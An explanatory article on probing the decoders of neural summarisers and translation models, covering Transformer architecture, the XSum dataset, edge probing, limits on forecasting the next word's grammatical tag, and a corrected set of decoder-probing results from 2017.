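# Probing the decoder of a neural summariser: what its internal states reveal about the next word

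## What is a summariser's decoder, and what is a probe?

A neural summariser is a neural network that takes a document and writes a shorter text with the same main content. In its classic form, it has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder reads the document and turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers. The decoder writes the summary one word at a time. Before each word, the decoder computes a vector of its own, which the network uses to calculate the probability of every possible next word.

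Researchers often study such networks by training a small classifier, called a probe, on these vectors. A probe might take the vector from just before the decoder produces a word and predict whether that word will be a noun or a verb. If it predicts well, the vector contained information about the word's grammar before the decoder produced it. The implications are less obvious, and depend on how the decoder works and exactly what information the probe received.

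### Summarising an article in one sentence

Summarisers come in two kinds. An extractive summariser copies the most important sentences from a document. An abstractive summariser composes new sentences, so it needs a decoder to choose each word.

Much of the evidence on summarisers' decoders comes from a dataset called XSum. Many BBC online articles open with a one-sentence summary written by a journalist. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, built XSum from 226,711 such articles published from 2010 to 2017, separating the opening sentence from the rest. The model receives the rest of the article and must produce the opening sentence. Researchers compare the model's attempt with the journalist's sentence, which is called the reference summary. The average article has 431 words and the average reference summary has 23.

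One XSum article describes how a middle-aged man and a young girl died when a plane made an emergency landing on a beach south-west of Lisbon. In the reference summary the girl becomes "a child", the plane becomes "a light aircraft", and the beach is described only as being in Portugal. Such rewording is typical of XSum. Narayan and colleagues found that 36% of the words in its reference summaries do not occur in the article, and neither do 83% of the two-word sequences. For CNN articles the figures are 17% and 54%. Copying a sentence from an XSum article works poorly, since even a program that uses the reference summary to pick the best match scores only 30 on ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words that runs from 0 to 100. A similar program that can pick several sentences scores 50 on CNN.

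Some of the new words add facts missing from the article rather than paraphrase it. Jiang, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2021), in *Enriching Transformers with Structured Tensor-Product Representations for Abstractive Summarization*, checked 100 XSum examples by hand and found such facts in 71 of the reference summaries. Presumably journalists who put a fact in the opening sentence often don't repeat it below. A model trained on such pairs learns to supply some details that are not in the source.

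### An example sentence and its labels

Suppose a summariser reads an article about an arrest and writes "Officers in Lisbon arrested a pilot". This sentence is short enough to label by hand.

| Word | Part of speech | Dependency label | Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers | plural noun (NNS) | subject (nsubj) | arrested |
| in | preposition (IN) | case marker (case) | Lisbon |
| Lisbon | proper noun (NNP) | noun modifier (nmod) | Officers |
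| arrested | past-tense verb (VBD) | root | none |
| a | determiner (DT) | determiner (det) | pilot |
| pilot | singular noun (NN) | object (obj) | arrested |

A word's part of speech (POS) is its grammatical class. The tags in capital letters come from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of labelled English text. A dependency label names the grammatical relation between a word and its head, the word it depends on. The labels here follow Universal Dependencies, a scheme in which a preposition depends on its noun. The main verb has no head and is labelled "root".

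Semantic roles describe who did what to whom. In "Officers in Lisbon arrested a pilot", the verb "arrested" describes the event, "Officers in Lisbon" fills the role ARG0, the agent, and "a pilot" fills ARG1, the patient. Roles differ from subjects and objects. In "A pilot was arrested by officers in Lisbon", the pilot is the grammatical subject but still ARG1. The sentence's only name, "Lisbon", has the entity type location.

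The label for "arrested" is less certain than it looks, because the word can be either the past tense or the past participle (VBN), as in "Officers in Lisbon arrested on Friday have appeared in court". After the first four words, both readings are possible until "a pilot" shows that the officers did the arresting.

### From the article to the next word

Nearly all current summarisers are Transformers, a type of network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation. The sizes below are from that paper's base model, and Jiang and colleagues used the same sizes for their summarisers. Suppose the decoder has written "Officers in Lisbon" and must now produce the fourth word.

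The model first splits the article into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the example, each word can count as one token. The model looks up a vector of 512 numbers for each token and adds information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through the encoder's six layers, each of which changes them in two steps.

It begins with self-attention, which moves information between tokens. From each token's vector the layer computes a query, a key and a value, all of them shorter vectors. It compares the query of one token with the keys of all the tokens by taking dot products, turns the results into positive weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. In matrix form, with d_k for the length of a key:

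Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

The softmax function turns arbitrary scores into weights that sum to one. Eight attention heads run in parallel, each with its own learned parameters, so one token can draw on several others for different purposes.

Then comes a feed-forward step, which treats each vector on its own. It expands the vector to 2,048 numbers, sets the negative ones to zero, and shrinks the result back to 512:

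FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

Each of the two operations adds its output to the incoming vector. This is called a residual connection. A normalisation step keeps the numbers in a stable range. After six layers, the encoder has one vector for every token of the article. Attention in the encoder runs over the whole text in both directions, so the vector for "Lisbon" now also reflects the sentences around it.

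The decoder also has six layers. It starts from the vectors of the tokens written so far, with a start marker in front. Each layer performs three operations.

1. *Attention to earlier output.* This is self-attention with a mask. The mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. When the fourth word is due, the decoder can draw on the start marker and on "Officers", "in" and "Lisbon".
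2. *Attention to the source.* Here the query comes from the decoder, while the keys and values come from the encoder's final vectors. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, write this cross-attention as Q = H_dec W_Q, K = H_enc W_K and V = H_enc W_V, where H_dec holds the decoder's vectors and H_enc the encoder's. The content of the article has no other way into the summary.
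3. *The feed-forward step.* It works as in the encoder.

Each of the decoder's six layers computes its own decoder state 4, the vector at the step that produces output token 4. These vectors depend on the article and on tokens 1 to 3, but not on token 4.

Only the last layer's vector, y, goes on to the final scores. The model takes its dot product with a vector for every token in the vocabulary and applies softmax:

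p = softmax(Eᵀy)

E is the table of token vectors that the model also uses for its input. The output p gives a probability to every token, perhaps a high one to "arrested", a slightly lower one to "detained" and a very low one to "banana". The designers did not build grammatical categories such as "verb" or "object" into this calculation, so if y contains any grammatical information, the model learned it during training.

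Details vary between Transformers. Jiang and colleagues started from the version in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019), which represents the distance between two tokens as a number added to their attention score. A larger difference is that language models with only a decoder now do most summarising. They take in the document as the beginning of the text they continue.

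### Training the decoder and choosing the words

During training, the model receives articles together with their reference summaries. The penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce it. In training, the decoder always continues from the reference summary rather than its own earlier output, which is called teacher forcing. For example, even if the model would have written "Portugal" as the third word, the fourth step continues from "Officers in Lisbon".

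When the model is in use, there is no reference summary, so the decoder has to continue from its own words, including any mistakes. It was not trained to do this. *Professor Forcing* (2016) reports that in recurrent networks, an older design, the internal vectors drift during free writing into a different region from the one they occupy under teacher forcing. A probe trained on vectors from one condition may therefore be less reliable in the other.

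A decoding method must still choose the summary's words from these probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. This is fast, but the most probable first token can lead to a less probable sequence overall. Jurafsky and Martin give a toy example with a vocabulary of "yes" and "ok". At the start, "yes" has probability 0.5 and "ok" has 0.4, so greedy decoding takes "yes". The best continuation is another "yes", at 0.4, which gives the sequence a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. Starting with "ok" would give a more probable sequence, because a second "ok" has probability 0.7, and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28.

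Beam search is a partial remedy. At each step, it extends each of the k best beginnings by every token in the vocabulary, scores the results by the sum of their log probabilities, and keeps the best k. Since longer texts accumulate lower probabilities, implementations often divide the score by the number of tokens. Beam search can still miss the most probable sequence, but it usually beats greedy decoding. In Jiang and colleagues' tests on XSum, moving from greedy decoding to a beam of four raised an ordinary Transformer's ROUGE-2 score, which counts shared two-word sequences, from 11.9 to 13.0.

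Beam search also makes a decoder state less closely related to the word that follows it. The fourth word of the finished summary may have ranked only second or third at step 4 and been kept because of the words that came after it.

### What a probe is

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the definition that most later work follows. Start with a model f that somebody has already trained for a task of its own, such as summarising. For an input x, write f_l(x) for the vector that the model computes at layer l. A probe is a second, much smaller model g that maps this vector to a property z:

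g : f_l(x) → z

To train g, a researcher needs a probing dataset, a set of inputs with the correct value of z for each. In the example, one entry would pair decoder state 4 at layer 3 with the label VBD. The researcher runs the model over many texts, stores the vectors and trains the probe on some of them. The result of the experiment is the probe's score on vectors held out from training.

The model f stays frozen throughout, so its weights do not change. If they changed, the model could learn grammar from the probe's labels, and the score would no longer measure what the vectors contained beforehand.

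The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds a constant to each result, and predicts the label with the highest total. For 48 part-of-speech tags and vectors of 512 numbers, that takes 48 × 512 + 48 = 24,624 adjustable numbers, compared with about 60 million in the ordinary Transformer that Jiang and colleagues trained. A classifier this small should be able to find what is already in the vector but not work out much grammar by itself. Belinkov stresses that the score still depends on the probe and the probing dataset as well as the model, and that a good score does not show that the model uses the information.

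Two common scores for a probe are accuracy and F1. Accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct. It is easy to understand, but it can be inflated when one label is common. For example, if 80 of 100 names in a test set are locations, a probe that always answers "location" has an accuracy of 80%. The F1 score is calculated for one label at a time and combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the probe's positive answers that are right, and recall is the share of the true cases that it finds.

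F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a test set contains 12 subjects, and a probe predicts "subject" ten times and is right eight times. Its precision is 8/10 or 0.80, its recall is 8/12 or 0.67, and its F1 is 0.73, which most papers would print as 73. To get one figure for a whole set of labels, researchers often add up the hits, false alarms and misses for all labels and compute F1 from the totals. This micro-averaged F1 equals accuracy whenever the probe gives exactly one answer per case and each case has exactly one correct label. Like accuracy, it depends mostly on how well the probe does on common labels.

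### Edge probing

A part-of-speech tag belongs to one word, a dependency label to a pair of words, and a semantic role to a verb and a whole phrase. In *What Do You Learn from Context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) used a single format for all of these so that they could test for different properties with the same kind of probe. They treated every label as belonging to one span of tokens or to a pair of spans. The method is called edge probing because linguists draw such relations as the edges of a graph.

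To identify the role of "a pilot" in the example, the researcher gives the probe the positions of the two spans, "arrested" and "a pilot". The probe only has to predict the relation between them.

1. It takes the model's vectors for the tokens inside the two spans, here three vectors, and shrinks each to 256 numbers. Each span has its own learned matrix for this, since a verb and its argument may call for different information.
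2. It pools the vectors within each span into one. It computes a weight for every token from that token's vector, makes the weights in the span sum to one, and adds up the vectors in those proportions. "Pilot" might well get more weight than "a".
3. It joins the two pooled vectors end to end and passes them through a classifier with two layers.
4. For each label separately, it outputs a probability between 0 and 1 that the label applies. The labels do not compete, so the probe can assign several of them or none.

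For a part of speech or an entity type there is just one span, and the rest is the same.

Pooling limits the probe to the vectors for "arrested", "a" and "pilot", so it never receives those for "Officers", "in" or "Lisbon". If the probe correctly labels "a pilot" as the patient, the model must already have encoded in those three vectors any information about the rest of the sentence that the probe uses.

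However, the probe could also have reached these answers from the words alone, since pilots get arrested more often than they arrest people, and "Lisbon" is nearly always a place. Tenney and colleagues therefore trained the same probe again on context-free vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence. This baseline measures how well the probe does without context. The table gives their results for the smaller version of BERT, a Transformer encoder from 2018 that reads a whole sentence at once. The scores are micro-averaged F1, and the probe on the full model could use a weighted mixture of all layers.

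| Property | Number of labels | Context-free vectors | Full model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 48 | 88.4 | 96.7 | 8.3 |
| Dependency label | 49 | 80.1 | 95.1 | 15.0 |
| Semantic role | 66 | 75.4 | 91.3 | 15.9 |
| Entity type | 18 | 90.9 | 96.2 | 5.3 |

The gains over the baseline show that context adds three times as much to BERT's score on semantic roles as to its score on entity types, where a list of names would be enough to get most of the 96.2. The raw scores in the second-to-last column hide this difference, because they are about equal for entity types and parts of speech and rather lower for semantic roles. How impressive a score of 90 is therefore depends on how much can be predicted from the words alone.

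In the same study, Tenney and colleagues replaced the trained weights above the word level in ELMo, a recurrent language model, with random ones. The probe still did clearly better than with context-free vectors. Training accounted for a little over 70% of the full model's advantage, and the rest came from the network's mixing of neighbouring words, which helps a probe even when the network hasn't learned how to mix them. They also tested a probe without ELMo's context, giving it the context-free vectors of two words on either side instead. This closed 79% of the gap between context-free vectors and the full model, averaged over all their tasks. Much of what these models' vectors add is thus information about the immediate neighbours, but not all of it. For dependency labels, the trained ELMo lost only 7 points of F1 between adjacent words and words with eight others in between, whereas the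 scores of the probes with a two-word window fell rapidly with distance.

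## How does probing a decoder differ from probing an encoder?

Tenney and colleagues trained a probe to recognise the part of speech of a word that was already in BERT's input. A probe of a summariser's decoder usually has a harder task, because it gets the vector from just before a word appears and must predict the label of a word the decoder has not read. Papers report both results as scores for "part of speech", but only the decoder score measures a forecast.

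### Recognition and forecast in symbols

Write x₁ … xₙ for the tokens of the article and y₁ … yₘ for the tokens of the summary. Encoder vector i is a function of the whole article:

hᵢ = f(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, xₙ)

Decoder state i is a function of the whole article and the beginning of the summary:

sᵢ = g(x₁, …, xₙ; y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

An encoder probe predicts the label of xᵢ from hᵢ, and xᵢ is one of the inputs to f, whereas Jiang and colleagues predict the label of yᵢ from sᵢ, and yᵢ is not an input to g. The mask alone would not exclude yᵢ, because it lets each position attend to itself, so Vaswani and colleagues also shift the decoder's input by one place. The start marker takes position 1, y₁ takes position 2, and so on, so that position i never holds the token it has to produce.

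Suppose the article contains the words "arrested a pilot". The encoder vector for "arrested" can draw on the word and on the object that follows it, which together make the past tense fairly obvious. Decoder state 4 can draw on the same article and on "Officers in Lisbon". It may well encode that the news is an arrest and that a plural noun still lacks its verb. But the next word could be "arrested", "detained" or "have", and the article and the preceding words don't determine which.

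This contrast is clean only in models with a separate encoder. A decoder-only language model also processes the article from left to right, so its vector for an early word contains no information about later sentences.

### One vector, two labels

Every decoder state sits between two words, and a researcher can label it with either.

| Decoder state | Last token read | Its tag | Token produced | Its tag |
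|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start marker | none | Officers | NNS |
| 2 | Officers | NNS | in | IN |
| 3 | in | IN | Lisbon | NNP |
| 4 | Lisbon | NNP | arrested | VBD |
| 5 | arrested | VBD | a | DT |
| 6 | a | DT | pilot | NN |

Besides BERT, Tenney and colleagues probed GPT, OpenAI's 2018 language model, a decoder that reads and writes from left to right. They treated it like an encoder and labelled each vector with the tag of its own input token. The probe scored 95.0 for part of speech, against 88.2 from context-free vectors, so knowing the word was enough for most of the score. The same vectors, texts and tags could be used to test prediction by labelling each vector with the next token's tag instead.

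Accuracy can differ greatly between the two labellings. Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, tried both on an English–Arabic translation decoder and got 86.7% for the word just read and 43.9% for the next word. The two labellings are easy to confuse because papers on language models often number a vector by the token it has read, so their vector i is decoder state i+1 here.

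A decoder cannot always determine even the tag of the word it has just read. When GPT reads "arrested", it has not yet seen "a pilot", so it cannot rule out the participle. *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities* (2018) describes a tagger built on a language model that reads letter by letter. The tagger gave the right tag 87.06% of the time at the last letter of each word. The best taggers do better, and the paper attributes the gap to this tagger having access only to past and present text.

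A decoder state sits between two words, and Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) measured which of them it mostly represents in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*. For each layer of a six-layer German–English decoder, they trained a small network to map a state into the space of the input token vectors, then looked for the nearest token in the same sentence. This recovered the token just read more than 98% of the time at every layer, and the token about to come 83.5% of the time at the best layer. Both figures would presumably be lower if the search covered the whole vocabulary instead of one sentence.

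Chen and colleagues mainly studied word alignment, which means finding the source word that an output word translates. The usual method uses the decoder's attention to the source at the step that produces the output word. They used the attention one step later, when that word had become input. Alignment error fell from 28.1 to 17.9 for German and English and from 16.0 to 6.6 for French and English. But they also changed the layer, from the second-to-last to one selected separately (layer 3 for German and English). When they averaged attention over all layers instead, using the later step raised the error for German and English from 39.8 to 45.5. Layer 3 attended best to the source of the word just read, and layer 5 to the source of the next word, so the right label for a decoder state depends partly on the layer.

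Current language models show a similar change with depth. In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors in each layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B with the model's own table of token vectors. This is a simple lens, a way to turn a middle layer's vector into a ranking of possible words. On 1,000 Wikipedia sequences, the vectors resembled the token just read in the early layers and the next token in the late ones, with the change at around layer 17 of 26. In a passage containing "musical chord into", the lens at "chord" returned "chord" up to layer 9, mostly the word "itself" in the middle layers, and "into" from layer 18 onwards. Lys and colleagues attribute the slow change to residual connections, which keep carrying the old token upwards although training rewards only the prediction of the next one.

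Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, had found the same direction of change using statistical measures of shared information. In left-to-right language models, information about the past fades towards the top layers as predictions about the future form. Models trained like BERT to fill in hidden words instead partly lose the token's identity in the middle layers and rebuild it at the top. A falling score in a decoder's top layers may therefore only mean that the researcher's labels describe the word just read rather than the next one. The faded information may still be present, however. The trained networks of Chen and colleagues still recovered the old token at every layer, whereas a lens detects only information that already resembles an entry in the token table.

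### Which words are still unread?

When a label covers several words, the probe's input may already contain part of the answer. Because of the mask, state j is computed only from tokens 1 to j−1. If state j is the latest state a probe receives, then of the first j tokens, only token j did not contribute to any state in the probe's input.

| Label | States the probe receives | Read by the latest state | Unread |
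|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech of "arrested" | 4 | Officers in Lisbon | arrested |
| Entity type of "Lisbon" | 3 | Officers in | Lisbon |
| Subject: "Officers" and "arrested" | 1, 4 | Officers in Lisbon | arrested |
| Determiner: "a" and "pilot" | 5, 6 | Officers in Lisbon arrested a | pilot |
| Object: "pilot" and "arrested" | 4, 6 | Officers in Lisbon arrested a | pilot |
| ARG1: "arrested" and "a pilot" | 4, 5, 6 | Officers in Lisbon arrested a | pilot |

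Take the determiner. The label describes "a", and state 6 has read "a". A probe can get this right without any forecast at all.

The subject link is more interesting because the decoder has not yet read "arrested". But the researcher's choice of states 1 and 4 already supplies the fact that the fourth word will be the head of "Officers". The probe only has to label the relation between a plural noun the decoder has already written and a head that comes after "in Lisbon", and in English that relation is nearly always subject. Similarly, once the decoder has written "arrested a", a coming word that depends on "arrested" is very likely to be its object. A probe could label both links correctly without identifying the next word as "arrested" rather than "detained", or "pilot" rather than "burglar". This is one reason to expect higher scores for dependency labels than for parts of speech from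 the same decoder.

Names have a similar problem. To label "New York City" as a location, a probe pools three decoder states, one from just before each word. The last state comes after "New York", which gives the probe a very strong hint, although the final word can still matter, since "New York Times" would be an organisation. For a one-word name like "Lisbon", the probe uses only a state from before the word is chosen. Even then, researchers apply the probe only where a name is about to come, so it doesn't have to detect that the next word is a name.

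Parts of speech are the clearest case when each word is one token, but many words are split into several. Tenney and colleagues give the example of "pineapples", which a tokeniser might split into "pinea" and "pples". The state that produces "pples" comes after the model has read "pinea", so it almost certainly contains the information that the current word is a noun. Only the state before the first piece makes a forecast about the whole word. The letter-by-letter tagger in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities* shows how predictions change as more of a word is read. For "youngsters", it predicted a pronoun at "you", an adjective for the next two letters, and a noun from "youngster" on.

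A decoder state can contain information about a word the decoder has not yet read. English makes this easy to test, because the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the sound of the following word. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) used a probe trained to map the state that produces the article to the last-layer state one position later, from which the model predicts the word after the article. In late layers, the correct word was among the probe's top five predictions up to about 90% of the time, far more often than for randomly chosen tokens. So state 5 in the example, which produces "a", may already contain a good deal of information about "pilot".

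In ordinary text, a decoder's states seem to carry information about only the next few words. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used 1,200 sequences from a large general collection and trained linear probes to predict the tokens that three models would write next. Accuracy fell with every additional step, and at eight tokens ahead it was no better than guessing from word frequencies. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found probes clearly better than random sampling only for the immediate next token. State 1 therefore probably contributes little about a verb three words away. When a probe succeeds on a long span or a distant pair, the information more likely comes from the later state, which is computed after the model has processed most of the words.

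### The highest score a forecast can reach

There is a limit to how well any probe can forecast a human-written word, however good the model. This limit is again derived rather than measured in an experiment, though Chen and colleagues use a similar argument. They imagine two translations of one sentence that are identical until some step, where their next words differ. The decoder computes its attention at that step before reading either word, so the attention is the same for both translations and cannot point to the right source word in both cases.

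The same holds for labels. Suppose that after a certain article and the words "Officers in Lisbon", journalists would continue with a past-tense verb 50% of the time, a present-tense verb 30% of the time, and something else 20% of the time. Decoder state 4 is identical in all these cases, so a deterministic probe must give the same answer every time. The best answer, "past tense", is right half the time, and neither a bigger probe nor a better summariser would raise that accuracy.

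In general, for a tag z:

expected accuracy ≤ average over contexts of maxᵤ P(z = u | x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The decoder's state is computed from the context, so it contains at most as much information about the next tag as the context does. If the likeliest tag had a probability of 50% at half the positions in a test set and 95% at the other half, the highest accuracy a probe could be expected to reach would be 72.5%. A score of 70% would then be close to the best possible, although it would be a poor result for a probe on an encoder.

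The limit is slightly different for F1 because the probes of Tenney and colleagues can give several labels at once. In ten cases with the 50/30/20 split, a probe that always predicts both "past tense" and "present tense" gives 20 labels, of which eight are correct. Its precision is 0.40, its recall is 0.80 and its F1 is 0.53, a little above the 0.50 for a single label.

The ceiling also depends on how fine the labels are. Merging past and present tense into "verb" raises the ceiling in the example from 50% to 80% without any change to the model. *Analyzing and Improving Statistical Language Models for Speech Recognition* describes this trade-off for older models that predict a tag and then a word. Having more tags makes the next tag harder to predict but makes the word easier to predict from its tag. Scores on Penn Treebank tags therefore can't be compared with scores on a dozen coarse classes.

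Experiments with people give some idea of how accurately the next word can be predicted in real text. Luke and Christianson (2016), in *Limits on lexical prediction during reading*, had 470 people guess each next word in 55 short passages, collecting about 40 answers for each of 2,689 words. Only 5% of the content words were highly predictable, and for most words another guess was more popular than the word in the text. Grammatical information was often predictable even when the word was not. Lopukhina, Lopukhin and Laurinavichyute (2021), in *Morphosyntactic but not lexical corpus-based probabilities can substitute for cloze probabilities*, found the same contrast in Russian. In their example, an accident is caused by a mobile phone "which distracted the …". Several nouns could follow, but in Russian nearly all of them would be in the accusative case.

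So the ceiling on accuracy should be well above that for the next word itself when predicting only its part of speech, but still well below 100%. We can't take the exact figure for a summariser from these experiments, because their participants had only the preceding text. A summariser also has the article, which must make many words easier to predict.

Lopukhina and colleagues also point out that a plausible wrong guess lowers accuracy as much as an absurd one. Scoring the probabilities avoids this. In the 50/30/20 example, a probe that assigns exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 1.49 bits, the lowest possible. A probe that puts 90% on past tense and 5% on each of the others (treating "something else" as one label) has a loss of 2.24 bits, even though both probes are right half the time.

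### When does the model choose the word?

The discussion so far concerns words that people wrote. Jiang and colleagues describe their probe as a search for "the decoder's internal decision" about a token before it is selected. Whether the state contains such a decision depends on how the token was selected. The analysis that follows is deduced from the decoding methods.

**Greedy decoding** fits the description best, because the last layer's state fixes the choice:

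yᵢ = argmaxᵥ eᵥ · sᵢ

Here eᵥ is the vector for token v in the model's token table. Since the same state always leads to the same word, the 50% limit no longer applies. A probe with access to the token table could identify the word every time and then look up its usual tag. A linear probe may still make errors, because it has only one row of numbers for each of the 48 tags, while the model compares thousands of tokens. Ambiguous words like "arrested" cause further errors, because their tags can depend on what the model writes next.

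The article and the earlier tokens completely determine the greedy choice, so chance does not limit a probe's score at lower layers either. But a lower layer's state may not contain that choice, because the remaining layers still have to compute it, partly from other vectors. A high score for the greedy word would therefore be informative at layer 2, whereas at the top layer it is almost inevitable in a working decoder.

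Under **teacher forcing**, the decoder receives the journalist's words in place of its own, so a label for the next token records the journalist's choice and the ceiling applies in full. A researcher could instead label the word the model prefers at each step, but the decoder never goes on to write the sentence that would contain it.

The probes of Jiang and colleagues mix the two situations. They trained on labels from reference summaries and tested on labels from the summaries that the model wrote. Such a probe learns which tag is most likely in human text, and this can differ from the tag of the model's most likely word. Suppose the decoder gives these probabilities after "Officers in Lisbon":

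| Tag | Words and their probabilities | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Past-tense verb | arrested 20%, detained 18%, seized 12% | 50% |
| Present-tense verb | are 26%, have 4% | 30% |
| Other | many words, each below 10% | 20% |

Suppose human writers would usually use the past tense at a given point, but greedy decoding produces "are". A probe that has learned the human odds perfectly will predict the past tense, and the test will count this as an error. *Where's the Plan?* avoids this mismatch by training and testing its probes on the models' own greedy text.

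How often this happens depends on how closely the model's probabilities follow human usage. *Predict the Next Word* (2024) compared the predictions of the language model GPT-2 with those of people who had guessed the next word of the same texts. GPT-2 reproduced the spread of human answers well where people hardly disagreed, but did worse after adjectives. A noun commonly follows an adjective, so the part-of-speech tag may be easy to predict there while the word is not.

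The states can also differ between human-written and model-written text. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that language models' states, when averaged over text the models had generated, had a structure that was missing from averages over a prompt, and warns against treating the two alike. The cause must be the text and its position rather than the act of writing, because a Transformer has no record of who wrote its input. If a researcher feeds a greedy summary back in by teacher forcing, with the same article, the decoder computes the same states again, apart from rounding.

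Beam search delays the choice of word. In the earlier "yes" and "ok" example, a probe that reads "yes" from the state before the first word is correct even though a beam of two returns "ok ok", because the state contains the model's ranking at that step, not the final choice. Jiang and colleagues do not give the beam width in their description of their probing data.

**Sampling** draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities. The ceiling on probe accuracy applies here too, but it now depends on the model's probabilities instead of the journalists'. The draw happens after the decoder has computed the state and adds information that was not in the network, so a probe can recover at most the probabilities. If the decoder gives past-tense verbs 50%, no probe of any layer can predict the tag of the sampled word more than half the time.

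## What did probes of translation decoders find, and why were two results corrected?

Other researchers had probed the decoders of translation models before Jiang and colleagues probed summarisers. An early and influential study found that a translation decoder contains far less grammatical information than the encoder, but the team later withdrew that conclusion. The team's original scores seem to have measured how well a decoder state predicts the tag of a word it has not read. A second team, which studied word meanings, also had to correct its decoder scores because of a programming error.

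### The published result

In 2017 Belinkov and colleagues trained translation models on transcripts of TED talks. The encoder and the decoder were both LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), recurrent networks that process one word at a time and carry their vectors forward to the next. Each had two layers and vectors of 500 numbers. As in a Transformer, attention gave the decoder access to the encoder's vectors.

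They froze the translator and ran its decoder on the correct translations by teacher forcing. They took the part-of-speech labels from automatic taggers because they knew of no translated texts tagged by hand. Their probe was a small network with one hidden layer. A linear probe gave lower scores but similar trends.

To compare encoders and decoders on the same language, researchers probed the encoder of an Arabic–English translation model and the decoder of an English–Arabic one. The probe chose among 42 Arabic tags and was right 89.62% of the time on the encoder and 43.93% on the decoder. Always guessing the most common tag would have been right about 20% of the time.

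Belinkov and colleagues considered whether the decoder's result was low because the model translated poorly. The English–Arabic model had a BLEU score of 13.4, against 24.7 for Arabic–English. (BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one.) But their French–English model scored 37.8, and a probe of its decoder still predicted only about 54% of English tags correctly.

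They then suspected that attention was the cause, because the decoder's vector might hold so much information for finding the right source word that it had little room for the current word. When they trained the models without attention, the encoder's score fell to 74.10% and the decoder's rose to 50.38%, which seemed to support the idea. They concluded that decoders with attention learn "impoverished representations" with little information about morphology, the internal structure of words such as plural and tense endings. A decoder could presumably still produce the right endings just by being a good language model.

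### The revised figures

In a revised version of the paper, the English–Arabic decoder scores 86.71% instead of 43.93%. The conclusion is now that the encoder and decoder differ little, and that attention hardly affects the decoder, which scores 85.54% without it. The revision also adds a table of scores for predicting the next word's tag, which helps explain the original figures.

| Decoder | Original score | Revised score, word just read | Revised score, next word |
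|---|---|---|---|
| English–Arabic | 43.9 | 86.7 | 43.9 |
| English–German | 53.6 | 94.3 | 53.6 |
| English–Czech | 36.3 | 71.9 | 36.3 |
| German–English | 53.3 | 93.3 | 53.3 |
| French–English | 54.1 | 94.4 | 54.1 |

All five original scores reappear, to the decimal, as scores for the next word. The 44.5% score of a decoder that builds its input words from letters does too. The most likely explanation is that the original experiment paired each vector with the tag of the wrong word, one position too late. This is an inference, because the revised discussion of the decoder and its appendix contain no explanation of what was wrong with the old figures, but it is hard to see how else so many numbers could agree.

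The revised text gives 85.54% as the next-word score for the decoder without attention, but 50.38% would fit the pattern. This is probably a copying mistake, since 85.54% is also that decoder's score for the word just read.

The corrected scores are less impressive than they look, because the decoder has just received the word being tagged. In a follow-up, *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2019) gave every word its most frequent tag, which was right 88.4% of the time for German and 90.1% for English. The test data were different, so the comparison is rough, but knowing the word is probably enough to achieve most of the German decoder's 94.3%.

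The original scores are more interesting, however, if the probe was predicting tags in advance. It scored 43.9%, more than twice what guessing the most common tag would score, on human-written words whose tags no probe could always predict. The low Czech score doesn't show that the Czech decoder was worse, because the Czech tagger distinguished 368 tags and the German one 54.

The follow-up avoids the ambiguity by stating that the researchers fed in the labelled word as the previous word and then took the decoder's vector. The models were larger, with up to four layers, and were trained on about 2.5 million sentence pairs. The probe was linear. For Czech, now with 1,004 detailed morphological tags, it scored 78.9% on the encoder and 81.8% on the decoder. It also scored higher on the decoder in several other cases, although the decoder could use only the preceding words of its own language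 while the encoder read the sentence in both directions.

In these decoders, the first layer was best for morphology, and in most cases accuracy fell gradually towards the top. The encoders showed the same decline, although they don't produce a next word, so the change described earlier, from the word just read towards the next one, may not explain it. Combining all the layers gave better results than any single layer, so the upper ones still contributed something.

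### A check that missed the problem

Mostly the same researchers had also noticed that the choice of word might matter. In *Understanding and Improving Morphological Learning in the Neural Machine Translation Decoder*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2017) repeated the comparison with detailed morphological tags, 214 for German and 368 for Czech. The encoders scored 89.5% for German and 77.0% for Czech, while the decoders scored 44.55% and 36.35%.

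They pointed out that a decoder's vector is trained to predict the next word, so the low scores might come from testing it on the current one. To check, they moved the labels one word later. Accuracy dropped by almost 15%, and they kept their original labels.

But their Czech score of 36.35% is practically the same as the 36.3% that the revised paper reports for the next word, from a very similar model with the same number of tags. If their labels were already one word late, moving them again would have tested the vector on a word two steps ahead, and one would expect the score to drop. The check compared two labellings without first establishing which word either described.

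Both 2017 papers found that removing attention improved the decoder's score by about six points in Arabic, German and Czech. Belinkov's 2018 doctoral thesis, *On Internal Language Representations in Deep Learning*, draws on both papers but reports little or no effect in all three languages.

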